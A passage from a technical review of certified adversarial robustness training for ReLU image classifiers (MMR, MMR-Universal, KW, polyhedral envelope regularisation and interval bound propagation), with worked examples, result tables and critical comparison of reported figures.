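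The 3.0% error for adversarial training was too low. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p \geq 1$*, attacked the same network with more PGD steps, several random restarts and the FAB attack, which raised its error to 4.7%. The combined network has a certified error of 3.6%, so it is provably more robust on these 1,000 images.

On CIFAR-10, the combination cut certified error from 88.5% to 54.2%, but clean error rose by eight percentage points. The adversarial baseline was mild, since only half of each batch consisted of adversarial examples.

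Croce and colleagues judged the combination better than KW overall for l∞, although KW had the lower certified error in five of the seven pairs of dataset and network. The combination had the lower clean error in all seven. On Fashion-MNIST, it had the lower error on both measures. With the convolutional network, its clean error was 14.5% against KW's 21.7%, and its certified error was 30.7% against 32.4%. On CIFAR-10, KW's certified error was six percentage points lower.

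For l2, KW did better on every dataset except traffic signs. This was expected because the only usable l2 verifier computes the same bound that KW minimises in training. Croce and colleagues also tested Hein and Andriushchenko's cross-Lipschitz penalty, which is older and simpler than MMR, on the MNIST network with one hidden layer at an l2 radius of 0.3. Its certified error was 7.2%, compared with 16.9% for adversarial training, 8.8% for MMR alone, 6.4% for MMR with adversarial training and 5.2% for KW.

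### Removing the region term

To test whether MMR needs its region term, Croce and colleagues compared networks trained with the decision term alone with networks of similar clean error trained on the full penalty. The table shows average l2 distances over 1,000 test images. The certified distances come from the incomplete verifier, and the attack distances come from the Carlini-Wagner attack.

| Dataset and hidden layers | Certified, full MMR | Certified, decision term only | Attack, full MMR | Attack, decision term only |
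|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| MNIST, 10 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 1.48 | 1.62 |
| Traffic signs, 1 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Traffic signs, 10 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 1.18 | 1.15 |

The region term always lengthened the certified distance, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.0 with one hidden layer and 2.4 to 5.3 with ten. The larger effect in deep networks makes sense because the slack from each unstable unit carries over into the next layer's bounds. The attack distances show no such pattern. On Fashion-MNIST with one hidden layer, the region term raised the certified distance from 0.31 to 0.50 but reduced the distance an attack needed from 1.30 to 0.85. So the region term reliably improves what can be proved, but whether it also moves the decision boundary away from inputs depends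 on the dataset.

Adversarial training had a similarly one-sided effect, usually lengthening the attack distance considerably but rarely improving the certified one. On traffic signs with one hidden layer, it raised the average attack distance from 0.57 to 0.66 but the certified distance only from 0.33 to 0.34. The MMR network's average certified distance of 0.69 exceeded the average attack distances of both the adversarially trained network and the KW network (0.63), so its average margin on this dataset was provably larger than either of theirs.

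### Verification time

MMR also made complete verification practical. Croce and colleagues ran the MIP verifier on 1,000 MNIST images at an l∞ radius of 0.1, using convolutional networks trained with different penalty weights λ. On the ordinarily trained network, the verifier took almost 2,000 minutes and settled about 1% of the images. The limit was two minutes per image, or 2,000 minutes in total, so nearly every image reached it, and verification without the limit would have taken much longer.

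For the MMR networks, the verifier took 35 to 79 minutes, or 2 to 5 seconds per image, and settled 99.3% to 100% of the images. Raising λ to 2 made verification faster and increased the share of images settled. At λ = 3 verification slowed down again, which Croce and colleagues attributed to the classifier becoming less robust.

On MNIST, the ReLU-stability loss gave a certified error of 5.7% on all 10,000 test images, while MMR with adversarial training gave 3.6% on only 1,000. Xiao and colleagues also trained a larger network, which had a certified error of 4.4% on the first 1,000 images, so part of the gap may come from the choice of images and the size of the network. On CIFAR-10, the two methods had the same certified error, but MMR with adversarial training had a clean error 3.5 percentage points lower.

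Xiao and colleagues also tested larger radii, for which neither MMR paper reports l∞ results. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the stability loss raised the share of images provably classified correctly from 7.09% to 20.27%, mainly because the verifier finished more often within its time limit. Clean accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. At 2/255, the provable share rose only from 45.53% to 45.93%. On MNIST, a heavier weight on the stability loss left 16% as many unstable units as training without the loss, made verification 65 times faster, and lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point.

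Wider regions should help most when the verifier works region by region. Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020) built such a verifier in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*. It starts in the linear region around the image and moves on to every neighbouring region whose hyperplane lies within ε, checking the decision hyperplanes in each. It is fast because it only computes distances to hyperplanes and never solves an optimisation problem, but it sometimes returns no answer. Its running time depends on how many regions it visits.

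The verifier had two minutes for each of 100 images at an l2 radius of 0.25. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with three layers of 40 units, it timed out on 37 images. On an MMR network for Fashion-MNIST with twenty layers of 100 units, it never timed out, certified 86 images and took a median of 0.057 seconds. The second network has almost 17 times as many units, though the datasets also differ. GeoCert, the exact search from *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, timed out on 50 of the same 100 Fashion-MNIST images. The MIP verifier timed out on all of them, so MMR training did not make it fast enough for this l2 test.

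Fromherz and colleagues trained a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with the ReLU-stability loss, which let them regularise more strongly. Their verifier reached a definite result for all 100 images at an l2 radius of 0.1 and certified 86. Only 27 of the 100 were both certified and correctly classified, so most of the certificates were for misclassified images.

Later methods also aim for stable units but use different penalties. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) encourages units to keep the same state when the input changes slightly, and reports more stable units and faster verification at comparable robustness on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) penalises an unstable unit by the smaller of |l| and u, where l and u are the lower and upper bounds on its input. This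 is the distance the nearer bound must move to make the unit stable. For bounds of −5 and 5, the penalty is 5 and its slope does not shrink, whereas the ReLU-stability loss is almost flat. Like the ReLU-stability loss, this penalty changes when a unit's weights are rescaled.

Verifiers can also use stability without special training. The method in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) checks for units that become stable once the search has fixed the states of some others, and it does not change the network being verified.

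### Exact distances and the Carlini-Wagner attack

When the decision hyperplane is nearer to the input than the linear region's edge is, MMR's theorem gives the exact input margin. The table shows the percentage of test images for which Croce and colleagues could prove the exact l2 margin on networks trained with MMR.

| Network | Traffic signs | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 99.97 | 11.22 | 0.20 |
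| Ten hidden layers | 94.86 | 9.90 | 0.06 |
| Convolutional | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

After ordinary training the share never exceeded 1.12%. The highest figure is slightly uncertain, because Croce and colleagues also report 12,596 of 12,630 images for that network, which is 99.73%. The success is limited to fully connected networks and mostly to one dataset. On MNIST, most images are much farther from the decision boundary than from the edge of their linear region, so the theorem usually gives only a lower bound.

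Croce and colleagues checked the Carlini-Wagner attack against the exact distances for the traffic-sign network with one hidden layer. For 9.1% of the test images, the attack's perturbations were at least 20% longer than necessary, and the largest excess was 235%. The attack took 16,327 seconds, while the exact method took 1,701. The comparison covers only one small network that MMR had made unusually easy to analyse, so the error rates may differ for other networks.

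The theorem's lower bounds are weaker than its exact results suggest. On the MNIST network with one hidden layer, the linear region around each image gave an average certified distance of 0.22. Searching neighbouring regions raised it to 0.29, but the incomplete verifier proved 0.69 for the same network. On Fashion-MNIST the corresponding figures were 0.30, 0.41 and 0.50. All three agreed only on traffic signs. Because the theorem's bounds are often weak, the certified errors reported for MMR come from other verifiers.

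### From two norms to all the norms between

A certificate for one norm guarantees little for another. The KW network trained for l∞ on MNIST had a certified error of 4.4% in that norm, but its certified error was 100% at an l1 radius of 1 and at an l2 radius of 0.3. Attacks in those two norms succeeded on fewer than 4% of the images, so the network may well be robust to such attacks, but the verifiers couldn't prove it for any image.

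Croce and Hein proposed MMR-Universal to cover all $l_p$ norms with p ≥ 1 at once. It combines l1 and l∞ versions of the MMR penalty, each with its own threshold and weight, and has no term for the norms in between. They justify this with a theorem about the l1 ball of radius $\varepsilon_1$ and the l∞ ball of radius $\varepsilon_\infty$ around the same image, where neither ball contains the other.

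Suppose first that the decision cannot change in either ball, and nothing more is known about the network. The guaranteed $l_p$ radius is then the length of the shortest change that leaves both balls. With d pixels, it is

$$\left(\varepsilon_\infty^{\,p}+\frac{(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_\infty)^p}{(d-1)^{p-1}}\right)^{1/p}$$

For an MNIST image with d = 784, $\varepsilon_1$ = 1 and $\varepsilon_\infty$ = 0.1, the l2 radius is $\sqrt{0.01+0.81/783}$, or about 0.105. An attacker reaches the edge of both balls by changing one pixel by 0.1 and spreading the remaining 0.9 of the l1 radius evenly over the other 783. The l∞ certificate alone guarantees an l2 radius of 0.1, so the l1 certificate adds only about 0.005.

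Much more follows if the classifier is affine. Take one change from each ball, say 1 in a single pixel and 0.1 in every pixel. The midpoint between them changes the first pixel by 0.55 and the rest by 0.05, which lies far outside both balls. But an affine lead that is positive at both ends of a line is positive all along it, so the decision is safe at the midpoint too. The guarantee thus extends to the convex hull of the two balls, the smallest convex set that contains both. The largest $l_p$ ball inside the hull has radius

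$$\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\left(\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty-\alpha+\alpha^q\right)^{1/q}}$$

where α is the fractional part of $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty$ and 1/p + 1/q = 1. In the example the ratio is 10 and α is 0, so the l2 radius is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.316. That is three times what the union of the balls guarantees.

The l2 number follows from the l1 and l∞ distances. Let m be the lead at the image and w its gradient. The distance to the boundary is m divided by the dual norm of w, so an l1 distance of at least 1 means that no entry of w exceeds m in size, and an l∞ distance of at least 0.1 means that the sizes of all the entries add up to at most 10m. The sum of the squared entries is at most the largest size times this total, or 10m², so the l2 distance is at least $m/\sqrt{10m^2}$ = 0.316. The distance equals this bound when ten entries equal m and the rest are zero,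 in which case the attacker's best l2 change is 0.1 in each of those ten pixels.

The hull formula does not depend on the number of input values, so the hull's l2 guarantee stays at 0.316 for CIFAR-10's 3,072 values and the same two radii, while the union's shrinks to 0.101. At the most favourable ratio of the two radii, the hull's l2 radius is about 3.8 times the union's on MNIST and 5.3 times on CIFAR-10.

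A ReLU network is affine only within a linear region, so the hull argument has to be applied to the hyperplanes around the image. If every region and decision hyperplane computed at x is at least 1 away in l1 and 0.1 away in l∞, then each is also at least 0.316 away in l2, and MMR's theorem certifies that l2 radius. This is why training widens the regions in both norms. But if another verifier certifies the two balls without showing that the hyperplanes lie outside them, the network may not be affine across the balls' convex hull, and only the l2 radius of 0.105 from their union is guaranteed.

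*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) later used the hull formula without a proof for the network. It trains adversarially against l1 changes up to 12 and l∞ changes up to 8/255, from which the formula gives an l2 radius of about 0.6. The paper treats this training as sufficient for robustness within that radius for an affine classifier, but only as plausibly sufficient for a ReLU network.

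### Certified results for three norms at once

Croce and Hein tested MMR-Universal on convolutional networks against an attacker who can make any change within an l1, l2 or l∞ ball. An image counts as certified only if it is certified for all three. The l1, l2 and l∞ radii were 1, 0.3 and 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 3, 0.2 and 4/255 on traffic signs, and 2, 0.1 and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The table compares MMR-Universal with adversarial training on the worst attack from all three norms. Adversarial training had a certified error of 100% on every dataset. The last column gives the lowest certified error of any other method. All figures are in per cent.

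| Dataset | Universal clean | Universal attack | Universal certified | Adversarial clean | Adversarial attack | Best other certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.04 | 12.4 | 20.8 | 0.80 | 4.9 | 99.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18.57 | 43.5 | 52.9 | 14.13 | 29.6 | 86.8 |
| Traffic signs | 15.98 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 8.80 | 45.2 | 80.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.96 | 63.8 | 64.6 | 35.41 | 57.1 | 98.0 |

MMR-Universal was the only method with useful certificates on all four datasets. On traffic signs, its certified error was lower than every other method's error under attack, except that of three-norm adversarial training, so it was provably more robust than the rest. Three-norm adversarial training had lower clean error and lower error under attack than MMR-Universal on every dataset. Error under attack is only a lower bound on worst-case error, but the gap on MNIST, 4.9% for three-norm adversarial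 training against 12.4% for MMR-Universal, is large enough to suggest that MMR-Universal is less robust there, despite its certificates.

Covering several norms also reduces robustness in each. On MNIST, MMR-Universal had a certified l∞ error of 12.4%, compared with 3.6% for MMR with adversarial training aimed at l∞ alone. On CIFAR-10, the errors were 63.8% and 54.2%, and MMR-Universal misclassified almost half of the unaltered images.

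Croce and Hein computed the certified errors in the table separately for each norm, without using the hull formula. They used the incomplete verifier for all three norms and also the MIP verifier for l∞, so the bounds are tightest in l∞. On MNIST, the error under attack and the certified error are both 12.4% in l∞, but 6.4% and 20.8% respectively in l1.

The l1 figure of 20.8% is also the certified error for all three norms together, so every MNIST image that lacked an l2 or l∞ certificate also lacked one for l1. The combined error can't be lower than the worst single error, and could be as high as the sum of all three if the failures fell on different images. On the other datasets, the combined error exceeded the worst single error by at most 0.9 points. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) analyses this overlap for pairs of norms and proposes certified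 training losses to increase it for l2 and l∞, but not for l1.

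## Linear bounds on the decision boundary over a whole ball

MMR can certify an image only within the linear region around it, because the affine function it uses may be wrong outside that region. Replacing that function with a linear one that never exceeds the true class's lead throughout the ball, whichever hidden units switch, removes this limit. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) builds the KW training loss on such functions. *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization* (Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk, 2019) instead uses them to measure distances, as MMR does.

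### Two lines around a ReLU

Suppose a hidden unit's input t stays between l and u over the whole ball. A stable unit is already linear there. For an unstable one, with l < 0 < u, the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) lies on or above the ReLU because the ReLU is convex. Below the ReLU, any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do. The unit's output r therefore satisfies

$$\alpha\,t\ \le\ r\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,(t-l)$$

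Wong and Kolter set α to u/(u − l), which makes the two lines parallel. For l = −1 and u = 3, the slope is 0.75:

| Input t | ReLU | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 3 |

The lines are 0.75 apart at every input. A lower line of slope 1 would fit better here and would cut the area between the lines from 3 to 2. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes CROWN, a verifier that uses slope 1 when u is larger than |l| and slope 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues kept the parallel lines for training because a shared slope saves memory.

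### From hidden units to the lead

To bound the lead over a rival class i, start at the output and work backwards. The lead is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Where a weight is positive, replace the output with its lower line, and where it is negative, with its upper line. This leaves a linear function of that layer's inputs, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Repeating the replacement down to the pixels gives

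$$f_y(x')-f_i(x')\ \ge\ U_i\,x'+p_i\qquad\text{for every } x' \text{ in the ball}$$

By Hölder's inequality, the right-hand side is at least $U_i x+p_i-\varepsilon\|U_i\|_q$ everywhere in the ball. If this lower bound is positive for every rival class, the image is certified at radius ε.

The method first requires bounds l and u for every hidden unit. In the first hidden layer these are exact. For a unit with weights w, they equal the unit's input when the network is evaluated at x, minus or plus $\varepsilon\|w\|_q$. In each later layer, the same backward procedure computes the bounds by treating each unit in turn as the output. These repeated passes take most of the computation.

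The two-unit network from the section on linear regions makes a small test case. At the image (1, 0), its hidden units receive h₁ = 2 and h₂ = −1. Let the lead over the only rival be r₁ − 0.5 − r₂, and let the attacker have an l2 radius of 0.28. Then h₁ stays between 0.6 and 3.4, so the first unit is always on. The second unit is unstable, because h₂ ranges from −2.4 to 0.4. Its output has a negative weight, so the upper line applies, r₂ ≤ (h₂ + 2.4)/7, and

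$$\text{lead}\ \ge\ h_1-0.5-\frac{h_2+2.4}{7}\ \approx\ 3.57\,(x_1+x_2)-2.27$$

This bound is 1.3 at the image itself, slightly below the true lead of 1.5. Its lowest value in the ball is 1.3 − 0.28 × 5.05 = −0.11, while the lead's true minimum is 0.1. So the image is robust at this radius, but the linear bound can't prove it.

### KW's loss

Wong and Kolter derived their bound from a linear program. They let every unstable unit take any output in the triangle between the upper line and the ReLU, which replaces the set of outputs the network can reach with a larger, convex set. Finding the true class's smallest lead over a rival class within that set is a linear program, but solving one for every image and every rival class would make training far too slow. Any feasible solution of the program's dual problem, however, gives a lower bound on that smallest lead. Wong and Kolter found that a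 single backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a solution, once l and u are known.

If $m_i$ is the lower bound on the lead over rival i, KW minimises

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y}e^{-m_i}\Big)$$

KW's loss is cross-entropy with each lead replaced by its lower bound, so it is never below the loss at the worst point in the ball. In the example, cross-entropy is 0.20 on the clean image and 0.64 at the worst point, and KW's loss is 0.75.

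On MNIST at an l∞ radius of 0.1, Wong and Kolter's convolutional network had an error of 1.80% on clean images, 4.11% under PGD, and a certified error of 5.82%. Correctly classified test images could be certified up to a radius of around 0.007 after ordinary training and around 0.1, the training radius, after KW. On the harder Fashion-MNIST, KW raised clean error from 9.36% to 21.73% and gave a certified error of 34.53%.

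### The envelope and partial credit

KW's certificate gives an image no guarantee unless the bound stays positive over the whole ball. Liu and colleagues get more from the same bound by finding where it reaches zero.

Each bound $U_i x'+p_i$ is zero on a hyperplane. Together, the hyperplanes for all rival classes enclose a polytope around the image, and within the ball this polytope never extends past the decision boundary. Liu and colleagues call it the polyhedral envelope. The distance from the image to hyperplane i is

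$$d_i=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{U_i x+p_i}{\|U_i\|_q}\Big)$$

and the certified radius is

$$\min\big(\varepsilon,\ \min_{i\ne y} d_i\big)$$

The proof is that any change shorter than this radius is also shorter than ε, so the linear bounds hold at the changed image. The change is also too short to reach any of the hyperplanes, so every bound, and therefore every lead, is still positive at the changed image. The theorem behind MMR has the same structure, with the distance to the region's edge in place of ε.

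The choice of ε involves a trade-off. A small ball caps the certificate, while a large ball makes more units unstable and moves the hyperplanes closer to the image. In the example, the true l2 margin is 0.3 and the region's edge is 0.2 away:

| ε | Limits on h₂ | Distance to the hyperplane | KW certifies | The envelope certifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −2 to 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | −2.25 to 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
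| 0.28 | −2.4 to 0.4 | 0.26 | nothing | 0.26 |
| 0.40 | −3 to 1 | 0.19 | nothing | 0.19 |

The largest radius this relaxation can certify here is about 0.265, reached when ε equals the distance to the hyperplane. Both methods can find this radius by searching over ε. With a single fixed ε that is too large, only the envelope can still certify a smaller radius.

Partial credit increases the certified distance most for networks trained without the bound. On a fully connected MNIST network with adversarial training, it raised the average certified l∞ distance at ε = 0.1 from 0.0021 to 0.0099. On the corresponding KW network, the average rose only from 0.0871 to 0.0928.

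The envelope also shortens the search for the best ε. When a trial at 0.28 fails, ordinary binary search gives only an upper bound of 0.28, while the envelope also gives a lower bound of 0.257. Liu and colleagues report that this cuts running time by about 25% on fully connected networks and 10% on convolutional ones.

### The penalty

Polyhedral envelope regularisation (PER) adds a hinge penalty on these distances to the ordinary loss:

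$$\mathrm{PER}(x)=\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{T}\max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{\tilde d_i}{\alpha}\Big)$$

Here $\tilde d_i$ is the signed distance to the i-th nearest hyperplane, α is now the distance at which the penalty ends, and γ is the penalty's weight. Liu and colleagues always used the T = 4 nearest hyperplanes. The signed distance is negative when the linear bound is below zero at the image, which can happen to a correctly classified image if the bound is loose enough.

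With ε = 0.28 and a threshold of 1.5ε = 0.42, the hyperplane in the example is 0.257 away and the penalty is 0.39γ. KW would give no certificate here, but the penalty still varies smoothly with the distance.

Early in training the bounds are too loose to be useful, so PER is off during a warm-up period. For convolutional networks, this warm-up uses adversarial training. In some experiments ε also grew during training, for instance from 0.0064 to about 0.1 by doubling every 20 epochs.

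The variant called PER+at combines the penalty with adversarial examples. One step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of 100 images and pick 10 or 20 of them at random.
2. Compute the linear bounds over the ball around each picked image.
3. Attack all 100 images with PGD.
4. For each picked image, measure the distances from its attacked version to the hyperplanes, and compute the penalty from them.
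5. Add the penalty to the average of the clean loss and the adversarial loss, and update the weights.

The hyperplanes don't change in step 4, since they depend only on the ball around the original image. But the attacked image can be up to ε closer to them than the original is, so with a threshold of 1.5ε, the penalty may continue until a hyperplane is 2.5ε from the original image.

Computing the bounds for only a few randomly selected images per batch keeps memory use within the limits of one graphics card. Liu and colleagues used 20 images per batch for convolutional networks on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. They justify the small sample by arguing that the decision boundary has a similar shape around different images, so increasing the distance to it for some images should help the rest.

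PER has two versions. C-PER computes the limits on hidden units with the full backward procedure, while I-PER derives each layer's limits from the layer before it, which is faster but gives looser limits. Both also work for smooth activation functions, which MMR cannot handle. For a sigmoid unit whose limits lie on either side of zero, Liu and colleagues enclose the curve between two tangents parallel to the chord that joins its ends. On a sigmoid network for MNIST at ε = 0.1, C-PER+at had a certified error of 11.9%, compared with 98.5% for adversarial training.

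### Does KW push safe images too far?

Zhang and colleagues conjectured that training on linear bounds over-regularises a network, restricting it more than robustness requires. They trained a small MNIST network with a later version of KW while raising ε from 0 to 0.3. The norm of the weights in one layer stayed flat until ε reached about 0.2, then began to fall as the certified error climbed. With their own method, CROWN-IBP, which combines linear and interval bounds, the norm kept growing and the certified error didn't rise significantly.

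Liu and colleagues proposed a mechanism based on how the two losses treat images that already have a certificate. KW applies cross-entropy to the lower bound m on a lead, and this loss keeps falling however large m gets. Its slope has magnitude 0.5 at m = 0, 0.27 at m = 1 and 0.05 at m = 3, so a certified image still affects the weight updates. PER's hinge has no slope once the distance reaches the threshold, which should let the network use its capacity for other images.

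The main test uses CIFAR-10 at an l∞ radius of 2/255 and the small convolutional network from the MMR experiments. Error rates are in per cent. The table gives certified error twice, first under the linear bound that KW uses and then under the complete MIP verifier.

| Training | Clean | PGD | Certified, linear bound | Certified, MIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KW | 39.27 | 46.60 | 53.81 | 48.00 |
| MMR + adversarial | 35.36 | 49.27 | 59.91 | 54.20 |
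| C-PER | 39.21 | 50.98 | 57.45 | 52.70 |
| C-PER+at | 28.87 | 43.55 | 56.59 | 48.43 |
| I-PER | 29.34 | 51.54 | 64.34 | 54.87 |
| I-PER+at | 26.66 | 43.35 | 57.72 | 47.87 |

I-PER+at matches KW's certified error under the MIP verifier, but its clean error is 12.6 percentage points lower than KW's and slightly lower than that of adversarial training (27.04%). On this network, KW therefore lost far more clean accuracy than was necessary to reach its certified error.

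Whether the hinge made the difference is much less clear. C-PER has the hinge and uses essentially the same linear bound as KW, but its clean error is the same and its certified error is higher. The large improvement appears only when training combines the penalty with adversarial examples. PER also keeps an ordinary loss on clean images, which KW's loss replaces, and that alone could explain some of the clean accuracy.

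Liu and colleagues tried adding a hinge to KW and saw no improvement. They explain that the scale of the logits varies between images, so no single threshold suits them all, whereas a distance means the same thing for every image. This is plausible, and it would make the normalised distance at least as important as the hinge. Adding a PGD loss to KW didn't help either. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, it raised the certified error under the linear bound from 4.44% to 8.12%. The two losses were simply added together, so a better weighting might have helped.

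The threshold is another problem for the argument. Liu and colleagues say they set it to 1.5 times the target radius, but their list of settings also pairs a threshold of 0.1 with a radius of 0.008. The only radius in these experiments that fits is 2/255. If that is the radius they meant, the penalty on CIFAR-10 ended only at about 12 times the radius, and the hinge can have exempted few, if any, of the images that were already safe.

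Weight norms are weak evidence too. Liu and colleagues report total norms of 18 for KW, 38 for MMR with adversarial training and 95 for PER+at. But rescaling the weights between layers of a ReLU network can change its norm without changing what it computes, and in the l2 experiments KW had a larger norm (71) than MMR with adversarial training (63). The distribution of certified radii is more direct evidence. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they searched for the largest radius with a certificate. The C-PER+at radii clustered just above the target of 2/255, while many more of the KW radii were unnecessarily large.

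Part of KW's clean error comes from this set-up. Zhang and colleagues list a later KW result at the same radius with a clean error of 31.72% and a certified error of 46.11%. The method and network differ from those in the table, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but linear-bound training can have a clean error below 39%.

The evidence for PER's advantage is stronger in l2, where the same linear verifier evaluates both methods. On CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 0.1, C-PER+at had a clean error of 25.8% and a certified error of 46.7%, compared with 40.2% and 49.0% for KW. Here too the penalty needed adversarial examples, since C-PER without them had a certified error of 63.4%. The weight γ also needs tuning, because as it grew, clean error rose steadily while certified error fell and then rose.

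### Larger radii and weakened baselines

For l∞ on MNIST, Liu and colleagues compared PER with published CROWN-IBP networks of the same architecture. The table gives the certified error under the MIP verifier, in per cent:

| ε | CROWN-IBP | C-PER+at | I-PER+at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.90 | 3.52 | 3.58 |
| 0.2 | 7.25 | 7.09 | 7.05 |
| 0.3 | 11.28 | 11.34 | 11.42 |
| 0.4 | 18.58 | 20.12 | 21.02 |

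PER leads slightly at the two smaller radii, trails negligibly at 0.3 and falls clearly behind at 0.4. This is partly because the relaxation loosens as the radius grows. The gap between a unit's two lines is u|l|/(u − l), which for the second unit in the example grows from 0.225 at ε = 0.25 to 0.75 at ε = 0.4. Liu and colleagues also cite work showing that losses built on linear bounds have a rougher surface than interval losses, which makes it harder for training to find a good minimum.

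The figures at ε = 0.1 also cast doubt on the earlier result that I-PER+at had a certified error of only 1.47% on the small convolutional MNIST network, against 4.40% for KW. I-PER+at's certified error is more than twice as high on the larger network in the table, and it is hard to see why.

On CIFAR-10, PER's lead over interval methods is partly an artefact of the comparison. To equalise computation, Liu and colleagues trained the interval baselines on the same random tenth of each batch, and they acknowledge that this greatly hurt the baselines' results. CROWN-IBP had a clean error of 58.3% and a certified error of 65.4%. They add that Zhang and colleagues' small network, trained without the subsampling, still has a higher certified error than PER, at 52.57% against 47.87%. But Zhang and colleagues' figure comes from a fast incomplete verifier, while PER's comes from the MIP verifier. Under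 the fast linear bound, no PER network in the CIFAR-10 table has a certified error below 56.59%.

### Tighter relaxations in 2026

The two-line relaxation treats each ReLU separately, so it allows combinations of outputs that no single input could produce. Choosing better slopes only partly fixes this. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes state-of-the-art complete verifiers as optimising the lower slope of each unstable unit and, where that isn't enough, splitting units into cases. Bounds that involve several units at once are tighter but add considerable running time, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) computes them only for selected units.

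Semidefinite relaxations also bound the products of pairs of units, which captures how the units depend on each other. *(DNN)²* (2026) reports that a strengthened version matched the exact MIP answer in 95% of verification instances. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) compared three relaxations on an MNIST network with one hidden layer at an l∞ radius of 0.1. The linear relaxation certified 12% of the images. The semidefinite one certified 86% but took 329 minutes per image. The paper's own relaxation, which bounds only selected products, certified 52% and took 0.31 minutes per image.

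Bounding each unit separately works poorly for l2 attackers because it replaces a ball with a box. In n dimensions, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this loss of precision by tracking how each layer stretches and rotates the set of possible inputs. On five networks without Lipschitz regularisation, this raised verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods.

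Tighter verification helps much less when a network was trained on a provable bound. On a KW network for MNIST at ε = 0.1, Maleki and colleagues' relaxation certified 69.7% of 300 test images, and a leading complete verifier certified 70.0%. Accuracy under PGD was 72.3%, so a perfect verifier could have certified at most 2.3 points more than the complete verifier did.

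## Interval bounds and losses that mix proof with attack

Linear bounds track how each hidden unit depends on the pixels. Interval bound propagation (IBP) drops this information and passes only a lower and an upper limit for each unit through the network. Its bounds are much looser, but training on them now produces the best certified ReLU networks for l∞ attackers.

### Passing a box through the network

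Suppose each input to a layer lies within a half-width $r_j$ of a centre $\mu_j$. For a layer with weights W and bias b, the outputs then have the centres and half-widths

$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the limits l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u). Repeating both steps gives limits for the last layer.

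Take the two-unit network from the earlier sections, with h₁ = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1, h₂ = −4x₁ + 3x₂ + 3 and a lead of r₁ − 0.5 − r₂ over the only rival. At the image (1, 0), with an l∞ radius of 0.2 and no limits on pixel values, IBP goes as follows:

1. At the image, h₁ = 2 and h₂ = −1. The absolute weights of each unit add up to 7, so each input can move by 7 × 0.2 = 1.4. This puts h₁ between 0.6 and 3.4, and h₂ between −2.4 and 0.4.
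2. After the ReLUs, r₁ lies between 0.6 and 3.4, and r₂ between 0 and 0.4.
3. The lead is smallest when r₁ is smallest and r₂ is largest, so it is at least 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.3.

The lead's true minimum is 0.1, so the image is safe, but IBP can't certify it. IBP's bound combines r₁ = 0.6 with r₂ = 0.4, which can't occur together because r₁ falls to 0.6 only if the second pixel drops to −0.2, and r₂ rises to 0.4 only if the same pixel rises to 0.2. The linear bound from the previous section partly accounts for this conflict and gives −0.13.

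With more than two classes, the trainer subtracts an incorrect class's last-layer weights from those of the true class, then applies interval arithmetic to the difference, because bounding the two logits separately would count the uncertainty in the hidden units twice.

Gowal and colleagues introduced the basic training loss in 2019:

$$\kappa\,L_{\text{clean}}+(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

$L_{\text{IBP}}$ is cross-entropy computed from the lower bounds on the leads, as in KW. During a ramp-up period, the radius grows from zero to its final value and κ falls from 1 to 0. The original method needed hundreds of ramp-up epochs to keep training stable.

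### Why loose bounds train well

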